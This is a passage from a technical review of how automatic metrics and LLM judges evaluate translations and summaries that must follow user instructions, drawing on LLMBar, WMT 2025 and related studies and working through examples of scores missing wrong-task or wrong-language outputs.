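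The researchers asked three language models to translate the posts without guidelines, with the guidelines for the right collection, and with guidelines for the others. For Tower-7B, a model trained specifically for translation, adding guidelines improved COMET by at most 0.6 points out of 100, and switching between sets of guidelines changed it by less than 0.5. These similar scores were appropriate because the translations hardly changed either, which suggests that Tower-7B was ignoring the guidelines. But Tower-7B also had the best COMET scores without guidelines on three of the four collections, so a high score is not evidence that a model will follow guidelines when it gets them.

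Gemma-2-9B did respond to the guidelines. Its COMET score on one collection, MMTC, rose by about nine points, mostly because the guidelines required it to keep usernames, which it had been leaving out. Every set of guidelines included this requirement, even those written for other collections, so the higher score does not show that Gemma followed MMTC's own rules. On the football tweets in FooTweets, the best score came from guidelines written for another collection, PFSMB. COMET did reflect one clear mismatch. Guidelines that required preserving slang lowered Gemma's scores on RoCS-MT, where the reference translations use standard language.

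Without a reference translation, even that signal mostly disappeared. CometKiwi gave Gemma's translations similar scores whichever guidelines Gemma followed, although those produced under the PFSMB guidelines, which kept the most slang and odd spelling, usually scored lowest. This is consistent with CometKiwi scoring standard language slightly higher, regardless of what the user asked for.

The study also reports scores for individual outputs, which the averages in IFMTBench do not show. One tweet reads "Dzeko smiling after the loss, niceeee #WorldCup". The guidelines required the model to leave the hashtag unchanged and stretch the equivalent German word, as the reference does with "schööön". Without guidelines, Gemma kept "niceeee" and translated the hashtag, and the output scored 78.3 on COMET. With guidelines, it wrote the plain German word "nett" and again translated the hashtag. This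 output broke both rules but scored 86.7, probably because "nett" is a German word.

In another example, a French speaker complains in vulgar terms about being woken up. The guidelines required keeping the vulgarity, and the reference kept it. Gemma's polite version, "a rough awakening", scored 72.7, while "a shitty wake-up" scored 73.0, a difference the researchers treat as negligible. The researchers selected these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. But the examples show that COMET can miss a broken condition even when the reference meets it.

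### Summaries with requirements

There is little direct evidence on summaries. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) paired 100 BBC articles with requests such as a history of a gold mine in bullet points or an account of a tourist board's work in three sentences. For each request, people ranked summaries from four OpenAI models and one human-edited summary.

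The researchers added these requests because evaluations of ordinary news summaries no longer separated strong models. Earlier work had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about equal on that task. With specific requests, GPT-4 scored 3.97 out of 5 for overall quality, while the GPT-3.5 version behind ChatGPT scored 2.90. The requests may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also chose complicated articles.

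They then tested 40 automatic evaluation methods, all of them LLM judges. The best, which had GPT-4 compare two summaries at a time, ranked the five systems in the same order as people did. But on individual pairs of summaries, its agreement with people was only 0.28, compared with 0.44 between the human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even the human ratings did not separately measure whether a summary met conditions such as using bullet points or having exactly three sentences. Annotators ranked summaries on overall quality in relation to the request, missing information, irrelevant information and factual consistency. The overall rankings agreed more closely with the rankings for missing information (0.61) than with those for irrelevant information (0.41), so a summary that covered everything but ran too long might have done quite well.

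*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) recommended defining a summarization task by characteristics stated in advance, as well as by its source and target texts. Two later studies of length control measure one such characteristic directly. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) uses the percentage of summaries over a character limit as its main result and reports ROUGE and BERTScore separately. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) reports the average difference between requested and actual lengths, alongside ROUGE, BERTScore and an LLM judge. Neither tests whether ROUGE or BERTScore matches human judgments of which summaries met their conditions.

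Adding words to a summary can never lower its ROUGE-1 recall. The F score does penalize extra words, but the gain from new matches can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the limit is 50 words, the reference uses all 50, and a 50-word summary matches 25 of them. Its F score is 2 × 25 ÷ (50 + 50) = 0.50. If the summary adds ten words and five of them match, the score rises to 2 × 30 ÷ (50 + 60) = 0.55. In this example, exceeding the limit raises the score whenever more than one in four of the extra words matches the reference.

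## LLM judges: reading the instruction does not guarantee enforcing it

A researcher can add a condition such as formal address to an LLM judge's prompt in one line, but COMET has no input for it. Whether the judge enforces the condition depends on the prompt's wording and on how the model responds to it.

### What the judge reads

A judge can score a single output, for example from 1 to 7, or choose the better of two outputs written for the same request. Scoring outputs separately is convenient, but judges often give two quite different outputs the same score. A forced choice avoids such ties, but some judges favor whichever output comes first, so careful researchers run each pair in both orders.

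The content of the prompt matters more. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested language models on tasks including translation, open-ended writing and summarization, then tested the same kinds of model as judges of the results. They used very different judging prompts for translation and open-ended writing. For translation, they adapted GEMBA, a prompt Kocmi and Federmann published in 2023. For open-ended writing, they wrote three prompts, one of them about following instructions.

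| | Translation prompt, adapted from GEMBA | Instruction-following prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees | Source, translation, names of both languages | User's full request, response, name of the language |
| Top score | 100, for a translation perfect "in both meaning and grammar" | 7, for a response that "fully adheres to all instructions" |
| Bottom score | 0, for "a broken or poor translation" | 1, for a response that disregards the instructions or is in the wrong language |

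The translation prompt contains the main part of the task, since it calls the output a translation and names the languages. A judge that applies this information should give "The capital of Australia is Canberra" a very low score. But the judge can't check whether a client wanted "Sie" instead of "du", because its prompt doesn't include such requirements. In the competition, the translating models received detailed instructions that varied with the type of text, but the judge's prompt left them out.

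The instruction-following prompt also has a weakness, because its lowest level is for responses with no apparent relation to the request. The sentence about Canberra is related to a request to translate a question about Australia's capital, so a judge might give it a 3, the level for following a small portion of the instructions.

An LLM judge can fail to enforce a condition even when its prompt states it. For the competition's automatic translation ranking, the organizers named the target language in the judge's prompt so that it would not give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Human ratings nevertheless dropped sharply for translation into Egyptian Arabic, where the models mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, and Kocmi and colleagues cite this as a limitation of the automatic metrics. The ranking averaged two judges with three learned metrics, so it is unclear how much the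 judges contributed to the failure.

### LLMBar: plain but right against polished but wrong

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the original test of whether judges enforce instructions. Each of its 419 pairs contains one output that follows the instruction and one that deviates from it. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the deviating output is often better written.

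| Kind of pair | Number | Origin of the wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing collections of human preferences |
| Neighbor | 134 | A good response to a similar instruction |
| GPT-4 instruction | 92 | ChatGPT's response to a variation that GPT-4 wrote on the instruction |
| GPT-4 output | 47 | GPT-4, told to write something unhelpful that looks correct |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

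For the neighbor pairs, a program searched the same collection for the most similar instruction below a similarity limit, so the two instructions were related but required different outputs. The right output usually came from a small 7-billion-parameter model, and the wrong one from a stronger model or a person. The researchers showed all the adversarial candidates to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders. They dropped a candidate if most of the eight verdicts were correct, and checked the rest by hand.

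One instruction reads "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4." A neighboring instruction asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The small model answered the first with 144, which the researchers corrected to 96, or 6 × 4². The response to the second explains the method in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s². As a response to the first instruction, it performs the wrong task because it explains the calculation instead of doing it. The explanation is also muddled, since it says to multiply a side by itself twice, which gives the volume. A judge should choose "96", even though the explanation looks more helpful.

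Some pairs are less clear-cut. In one, the wrong output is a detailed plan for a school science project to build a time machine. It is the kind of text the user wanted, but it fails because time machines are impossible. Still, people find the right choices fairly obvious. Researchers who had not written the items agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs, including 57 of the 60 adversarial ones.

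The next table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over both orders. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Natural pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial, with rules | Adversarial, with rules and aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.0 | 32.6 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
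| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 38.9 |

ChatGPT and Llama 2 chose the wrong output in about two thirds of the adversarial pairs. ChatGPT's result is partly due to the filtering, which kept the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong. But Llama 2 was not used in the filtering and did about as badly.

Under the rules, the judge must put following the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and must fault outputs that contain more or less than the instruction asks for. The judge also writes two aids before choosing. One is a set of up to three questions specific to the instruction, such as whether a response gives exactly three health tips. The other is its own response, for comparison. Together, the rules and aids raised GPT-4's agreement with human annotators by almost ten points.

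Other methods helped less. When GPT-4 already had the rules, asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy on adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favored the polished output even more. A discussion among several judges with different roles reached 78.9%. Having GPT-4 reconcile the conflicting verdicts it gave when the order of the two outputs was swapped made it more consistent but no more accurate.

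When GPT-4 scored each output separately, it got 74.0% with the plain prompt and 80.8% with the rules, nearly the same as when it chose between them. Separate scoring was much less useful with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT gave both outputs the same score in 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the kind of pair and the prompt. A researcher relying only on those scores would often see no difference between an output that followed the instruction and one that did not.

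### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer judges do better, though some only slightly. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, ran four of them on all 419 pairs. The judges could declare a tie, which counted as half correct. Yin also used GPT-4.1 Mini to translate the instructions and outputs into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and prompted it to preserve every mistake.

| Judge | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese | Correct in mixed text | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese |
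|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% |

These figures give every pair equal weight. Calculated the same way, GPT-4's 2023 scores are about 76% with the plain prompt and 87% with the rules and aids. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini scored only slightly above GPT-4 with the plain prompt, while DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GPT-4's best result. All four newer models are small or fast. There appear to be no published LLMBar scores for the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. The pairs have been public since 2023, so some newer models may have seen them in training.

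The two most accurate judges also wrote the most. By Yin's usage figures, Gemini and DeepSeek produced about 515 and 407 tokens (words or parts of words) per verdict, compared with 123 for Claude Haiku and 55 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This seems to conflict with the finding that explanations made GPT-4 less accurate. Perhaps newer models reason better about instructions, but four judges are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

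Very small judges still struggle. *VERA* (2026) presents a training method that raised accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 59.6% to 65.0% for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 57.1% to 70.2% for one with 14 billion. The same two judges reached only 57% and 62% on JudgeBench, a later test that pairs an objectively correct response with an incorrect one. JudgeBench tests correctness more than instruction following, so those scores indicate how weak such judges are in general.

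Changing the language of the pair altered 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts across all four of Yin's judges. When Yin showed the judges an English response beside its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often, so a simple preference for English does not explain the altered verdicts.

Some of the changed verdicts reflect ordinary instability. Swapping the order of the two outputs changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts in English and 9.3% of DeepSeek's, nearly as many as translating the whole pair into Chinese did. But every judge was less accurate in both translated versions, and random changes would not lower accuracy so consistently. The translations may also have damaged some items, since an instruction about an English idiom can stop making sense in Chinese. After removing 19 pairs that an automatic check flagged as suspicious,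 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed. The check looked only for missing text, sharp drops in length and altered numbers, so it could have missed subtler damage.

### Judging ordinary outputs

The WMT 2025 competition tested LLM judges on responses that were not designed to mislead them. For open-ended writing, 16 models responded to 46 prompts in each of ten languages, and people and judges rated the responses on the same three scales. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 agreed with people on which of two models was better in 95% of comparisons. But for two responses to the same prompt, GPT-4.1's ratings agreed with people's only 59% of the time on which followed the instructions better or whether they tied. Its agreement on naturalness was lower, at 54%, so instruction following was not unusually hard to judge.

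The judges had few clear failures to catch. On the seven-point scale for instruction following, people gave the ten best models average scores between 6.02 and 6.25. Kocmi and colleagues had also excluded several of the models with the worst failures before any rating began. In summarization, they dropped two EuroLLM models that often copied the reviews instead of summarizing them, and Command R7B, which wrote Polish when asked for Czech. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it means the judges never had to score those failures.

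GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks on every criterion to almost all the remaining summaries from at least four of the models. Agreement on individual outputs, averaged over the criteria, was at most 51% for summarization and 49% for translation.

The organizers ran into wrong-task outputs while preparing the competition. They had four language models adapt the English writing prompts to other languages, and worried that a model would answer a prompt instead of adapting it. Instead of using a judge to catch this, they threw out any version that scored below 30 on chrF against Google's translation or was more than 50% longer, and people then reviewed the rest. An answer to a writing prompt is usually much longer than the prompt, so a crude check works well there. It would work less well for the question about Australia's capital, where the answer is about as long as the translation.

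*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) more explicitly separated completing the request from other qualities. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, choosing the better response or a tie on each of five criteria. One criterion, relevance, was which response "completes the user's request". Twelve LLM judges compared the same pairs on the same criteria. Their agreement with the annotators was measured with macro-F1, which averages the F scores for the three possible verdicts so that a judge cannot do well by always giving the most common one.

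Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on relevance, with 58.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 53.1. Most judges called far fewer ties than the annotators did. The five best judges also shared many errors. On 10.4% of relevance comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. Only one annotator labeled each pair, and a second person reviewed the label, so some of those verdicts may have been reasonable.

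Ten of the twelve judges favored longer responses more than people did. Averaged across the criteria, judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. The gap was widest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and narrowest for relevance, at 1.4. For overall quality, it reached 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. A researcher who wants to know whether an output did the task should therefore ask the judge that directly instead of asking about overall quality. However, judges were most likely to favor the response in first position when they assessed relevance.

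Mikhailov and colleagues found that some judges also favored responses from their own model family. This bias appeared in nine of the twelve combinations they tested, ranged from 5 to 11 points, and was strongest for overall quality and naturalness.

### Unable to see the failure, or swayed by polish

A judge that picks a polished output that breaks the instruction may have missed the failure, or it may have noticed the failure and given more weight to the writing. Accuracy below 50% can result from either, because a judge that misses the failure has little but the writing to compare and so will also choose the polished output.

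Changing the judge's priorities while keeping the same pair of outputs helps, and the rules in LLMBar did roughly that. The rules give no hint about which output fails, so they should have made little difference if GPT-4 had simply been unable to detect the failures.

| Kind of pair | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, with rules | Average of Yin's four judges, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
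| Neighbor | 64.2% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4 instruction | 76.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 output | 76.6% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
| Manual | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |

The rules helped most when the wrong output was a good response to some other instruction. GPT-4 could evidently recognize many of those mismatches but had been basing its verdicts on something else. The rules barely helped with outputs that GPT-4 had written to look correct, where the judge has to find a hidden flaw. These pairs are also the hardest for the newer judges. There are only 47 of them, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gain on neighbor pairs was much larger, at 14 points. The comparison is imperfect because the rule against extra content also counts against some of the longer wrong outputs.

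For weaker judges, inability looks like the better explanation. The rules did not help ChatGPT. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to score outputs, used a scoring guide whose only criterion was whether the output followed the instruction. It scored one output at a time, so it never had to weigh a polished output against a plain one. Its scores still favored the right output in only 48% of adversarial pairs. Giving it a GPT-4 response for comparison raised that to 60%.

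Further experiments by Zeng and colleagues separate the two explanations more sharply. In one, each instruction set a condition on the wording of the response and explicitly allowed the response to sacrifice quality to meet it. A judge that understood this had no reason to reward polish. GPT-4 with the rules chose correctly only 46.6% of the time, and the aids raised this only to 55.6%, so it apparently could not check such conditions reliably.

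In another experiment, the instruction asked for an unhelpful response. GPT-4 with the rules picked the unhelpful one 97.5% of the time, which shows it could put the instruction above quality when the difference was easy to see. Llama 2 did so only 5.9% of the time. In a third experiment, the judge had to pick the correct sum in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. GPT-4 was right 21.3% of the time with the rules, and 93.5% once it had also written its own questions and answer. It could work out the correct sum, but with the rules alone it had not done so before choosing.

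As a judge in 2023, GPT-4 both favored polished responses and failed to detect some that didn't follow the instruction. Adding a few sentences about priorities to its prompt removed much of the preference for polish where the mismatch was plain. Most of the remaining errors look like failures to detect the mismatch.

A judge can also interpret the instruction more loosely than people do. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) studies ways of pushing a model toward a chosen topic, including steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it writes. A 32-billion-parameter judge scored the results from 0 to 2 on fluency, presence of the topic, and whether they followed a simple prompt such as "Describe a place". The researchers scored 1,200 of the same texts themselves, using the judge's instructions.

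The judge and the researchers agreed least on whether a text followed the prompt. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46, compared with 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for topic. In 176 cases the judge gave a 2 where the researchers gave a 1. Most of these texts merely elaborated on the prompt. For instance, a model asked to "Explain a belief" wrote a definition of the word "belief". The researchers wanted it to pick a belief and explain it, but the judge accepted a text on the right subject.

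The judge's reading of that prompt is not absurd, and Macocco and colleagues report that once they account for this one pattern, agreement is close to the level on the other criteria. Polished writing does not explain the difference, because the judge scored one text at a time and rated fluency separately.

A judge's explanation does not reliably reveal which problem the judge has. In PRIMEAPE, people read the judges' explanations without seeing the responses and tried to infer the verdict. When the judge disagreed with the human label, readers inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from only 2%. The explanations consistently supported the judges' verdicts, so a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the verdict was right.

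### How much criteria and stronger judges help

LLM judges are still a better choice than BLEU despite these problems. A judge that is given the request and told what to check does far better than the worst results suggest, and newer models have further narrowed the gap with human annotators. On LLMBar as a whole, DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 90.5%, close to the 94% rate at which the researchers agreed with each other.

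Removing explicit criteria from a judge's prompt shows their value most clearly. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge four kinds of writing task: filling a gap in a text, expanding an outline, revising a draft from feedback, and writing from scratch. The judge's normal prompt included a scoring rubric, a list of traits to look for, and a reference text, usually by a professional writer. The researchers took pairs of responses that expert annotators had scored and checked how often the judge preferred the one the experts had scored higher.

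| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the rubric lowered the judge's accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and removing the reference lowered it by 16 to 36. For writing from scratch, the judge without a reference was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even a judge as capable as GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4, still depends heavily on what else is in its prompt.

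The experiment measured agreement about overall writing quality, and instruction-following was only part of that. The size of the reference's effect may also be specific to this benchmark. The researchers worked backward from finished texts to write the instructions, so each reference probably shows details of length, style or content that its instruction leaves vague. A user who types a new request has no such text to give the judge.

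A judge must also be able to apply the criteria it is given. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two LLM judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 300 responses from a very small model. They had the instruction and a rubric that included correctness, instruction following and other qualities. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.34 and 0.28, while human raters correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. The judges overrated the responses by about 10 and 23 points on a 100-point scale. They did so consistently, giving the same score three times in a row to 92% and 97% of the responses.

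Asking a narrow question is not always enough either. The GPT-4o-mini classifier mislabeled many of ONLINE-B's Russian translations as answers. These models are small or older, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

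## Why agreement with human ratings does not reveal the gap

Researchers choose metrics largely by how well their scores agree with human ratings. Every year WMT, the machine translation conference, collects outputs from competing systems, pays people to rate them, and compares the ratings with each metric's scores. A metric that overrates wrong-task outputs can still do well on this test, partly because of what the test counts and partly because of which outputs it includes.

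### Two measures of agreement

For single outputs, the traditional measure is Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 when metric scores rise in a straight line with human ratings and 0 when the two have no linear relation. With h for a human rating, m for a metric score and a bar for an average, the formula is:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

For whole systems, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human ratings favor the same system:

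pairwise accuracy = pairs ordered as people order them ÷ all pairs

Here is an invented example, in which four systems translate 20 questions. System D answers the first question and translates the other 19.

| System | Human rating, first question | Metric, first question | Human average, all 20 | Metric average, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| B | 80 | 84 | 81 | 84 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 66 | 79 |
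| D | 0 | 76 | 72 | 82 |

On the first question, the human ratings average 60 and the metric scores average 82. The numerator of the correlation formula is (30 × 6) + (20 × 2) + (10 × −2) + (−60 × −6) = 560, so r = 560 ÷ √(5,000 × 80) = 0.89. The correlation is high even though the metric gave D's worthless output 76, only four points less than a translation people rated 70. Scoring D's output lowest raises r, and the small size of the penalty has little effect on it.

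People and the metric both rank the systems A, B, D, C, so all six pairs agree and pairwise accuracy is perfect. The zero lowered D's human average from about 76 to 72, but no other system was in that range. If C's human average had been 74 instead of 66, people would have ranked C above D, and accuracy would have been 5 out of 6. The failure affects pairwise accuracy only when another system's human average is close enough to D's for the order to change.

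Now suppose the metric gives D's answer 86, more than the translations by B and C. The correlation for that question falls to −0.10, so Pearson correlation can reveal a severe failure. But a few extreme values can distort it, which is one reason WMT now ranks outputs instead. A ranking measure penalizes putting an answer above a good translation no more than swapping two translations that people rated a point apart. The metric gets two of the six comparisons for that question wrong. If it orders the outputs for the other 19 questions perfectly, it is right in 118 of 120 comparisons, or 98%.

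### What happens to a 5% failure rate

Published COMET scores give a more realistic case. In the tests by Zouhar and colleagues, translations into Russian averaged 0.853, and Ukrainian translations submitted as Russian averaged 0.797. If 5% of a system's outputs come out in Ukrainian, its average becomes:

0.95 × 0.853 + 0.05 × 0.797 = 0.850

The system's score has fallen by 0.003. If human raters gave the Ukrainian outputs 0 out of 100 and the rest 85, their average rating would fall by more than four points.

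*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) estimates how large a score difference between two systems must be to be meaningful. For the same version of COMET, a gap of 0.0041 gives 80% confidence that the difference in COMET scores is statistically significant, while a gap of 0.017 gives 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. By this arithmetic, the share of Ukrainian outputs would have to exceed 7% to reach the first threshold and 30% to reach the second. These figures are rough because the thresholds pool 14 language pairs and the Ukrainian scores come from another test set.

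Averaging hides a failure when it is rare and the metric also penalizes it lightly. Rarity alone is not enough. Blank outputs scored 0.316 in the same tests, so replacing 5% of the Russian translations with blanks would lower the average by 0.027, which exceeds both thresholds.

A rate of 5% is plausible. *In the Blind* (2026) describes an attempt to build substitute references for WMT 2026 by automatically picking the best available translation of each document. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations, or 4.7%, as being in the wrong language. These were concentrated in a few languages. Of the 198 translations selected for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 for Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. The program made mistakes, particularly with Indonesian, so the true total is probably somewhat lower. Using a wrong-language translation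 as a reference would be worse than missing the error, because a metric would then give higher scores to other systems that made the same mistake.

### The 2025 results

WMT's 2025 evaluation task compared 48 metrics and judges. For systems, it used soft pairwise accuracy, which refines pairwise accuracy by also checking whether the metric's scores and the human ratings give equal confidence that one system is better. For single outputs, it compared translations of the same source, counted ties, and allowed small differences in each metric's scores to count as ties. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

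| Metric | Uses a reference | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, built on OpenAI's o3 | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER without a reference | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 as judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
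| COMET | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Large language model judges were best at ranking systems. On single outputs, the top three were older metrics that compare the output with a reference. YiSi-1, which works much like BERTScore, came first, followed by chrF and BERTScore. The judges probably did worse on single outputs partly because they often give several outputs the same score, which counts as an error unless the human ratings tie too.

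The strength of the old metrics surprised the organizers, who do not claim to have explained it. The 2025 sources were deliberately difficult, the segments were longer and fewer, and the languages were more varied. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy barely changed the results. COMET did poorly partly because some developers tune their translation systems to score well on such metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET's agreement with human ratings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed the same.

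None of these figures measures how a metric treats task failures, although the same data contain many outputs in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. These outputs reached the human raters because the automatic filter found no major problem with them.

The organizers therefore tested separately how well each metric could detect catastrophic outputs, defined as those the first human rater scored below 10 out of 100. The next table gives F scores in percent, which combine the share of catastrophic outputs that the metric flagged with the share of flagged outputs that were catastrophic.

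| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| CometKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| COMET | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 12 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 | 9 |
| TASER without a reference | 76 | 36 | 23 | 45 | 12 |

The first three columns show the languages where wrong-language, wrong-dialect or wrong-script output was a critical problem. In those languages, the second human beat every metric, including those not shown. In Icelandic and Russian, some metrics matched or beat the second human. People agree much more closely about plain task failures than about which ordinary translations are terrible.

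This ranking of metrics is also very different from the previous one. CometKiwi was among the worst at ranking systems but among the best at finding catastrophic outputs. TASER without a reference was near the top at ranking systems but was poor at finding catastrophic outputs in Serbian. A researcher who chose a metric for its agreement with human ratings of systems would learn little about whether it detects unusable translations.

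Even the scores in this table overstate how well the metrics work, because each metric got the cutoff that worked best for it in hindsight. The Arabic column is the least informative. About twenty metrics share its lowest score, 76%, which is probably what a program would get by flagging every output. If so, around 61% of the rated Arabic outputs were catastrophic, and COMET's 79% is hardly better than flagging everything.

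chrF's 17% for Serbian is puzzling, since Latin letters match almost nothing in a Cyrillic reference and such outputs should be easy to pick out. Perhaps raters gave ordinary scores to some of the Latin-script translations, which Serbian readers can read perfectly well. chrF would then have raised many alarms that counted as false.

The data show little about other task failures because, for most language pairs, raters marked errors without categorizing them. A score of 3 could mean the wrong language, nonsense or an answer to the source. The data also depend on which outputs were rated. The organizers selected about 20 systems per language pair, partly by an automatic ranking, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that this ranking may favor systems that use quality estimation to choose among candidate translations. However, people rated only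 the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, which probably included more failures than a random sample would have.

### Metrics that see only half the problem

Lavie and colleagues also included two *sentinel metrics*, models without the information needed to judge a translation properly. One is given only the output, and the other only the source. If either model's scores agree well with human ratings, a metric can score well on the test without comparing source and output.

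The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot tell systems apart. Its agreement with human ratings of systems was 0.509, roughly what a metric with no information would score. Its agreement on single outputs was 0.193, because it can be right only when people also rated two outputs equally.

The output-only sentinel scored 0.572 on systems and 0.494 on single outputs. Both scores are well below those of the best metrics, and the organizers are satisfied that the sentinels rank low. But the sentinel scored higher than CometKiwi on both measures, although CometKiwi also reads the source, and slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on single outputs. Tuned translation systems can't explain CometKiwi's lower scores, because when the organizers removed them, the sentinel rose to 0.684 on systems and CometKiwi only to 0.551.

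The sentinel would give "The capital of Australia is Canberra" the same score whether the source was a question about Australia's capital, a statement about it or a recipe for soup, so it cannot detect an answer given in place of a translation. It can still outperform a widely used metric, which means that much of the variation in human ratings follows from the output alone, probably from how well the text reads. A metric could therefore ignore the source and still get a respectable agreement score, though the result does not prove that CometKiwi does so.

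### What the raters are told to do

A metric can learn to penalize wrong-task outputs only if human raters do so first. WMT has used three main rating methods.

In **direct assessment**, raters give each translation one overall score from 0 to 100. The guidelines that Zouhar and colleagues cite reserve 0 for a translation that preserves no meaning. A blank output therefore gets 0, but the guidelines don't settle how to score the sentence about Canberra, which keeps the topic but not the question.

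In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), raters mark each error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In 2025, the penalty was generally one point for a minor error and five for a major one. If a rater marked an answer given in place of a translation as one major error, it would lose no more points than a translation with one badly mistranslated word. Raters can also mark an output as a non-translation, which carries a larger penalty, but at WMT 2024 they were inconsistent about when to do this for refusals and for outputs with added commentary.

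In **Error Span Annotation** (ESA), which WMT used for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025, raters mark errors as minor or major without categorizing them, then score the translation on a slider where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) includes an LLM prompt, based on the ESA guidelines, that classifies added text such as "Here is the translation", or a second translation, as a major error.

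So the instructions cover some task failures, and raters generally recognize the obvious ones. In the 2025 data, many segments were in the wrong dialect, and raters marked them as errors from beginning to end. The two raters' close agreement on Egyptian Arabic is further evidence. When failures this obvious go undetected, the problem is mostly with the metrics.

We can be less confident that raters notice small failures. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA ratings with a more thorough process by highly skilled professional translators. The translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, but the raters had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Most of the additional errors were presumably subtle, and the comparison does not separate broken instructions from other errors. Still, a hurried rater could overlook a missed glossary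 term in a fluent sentence, especially without the glossary at hand.

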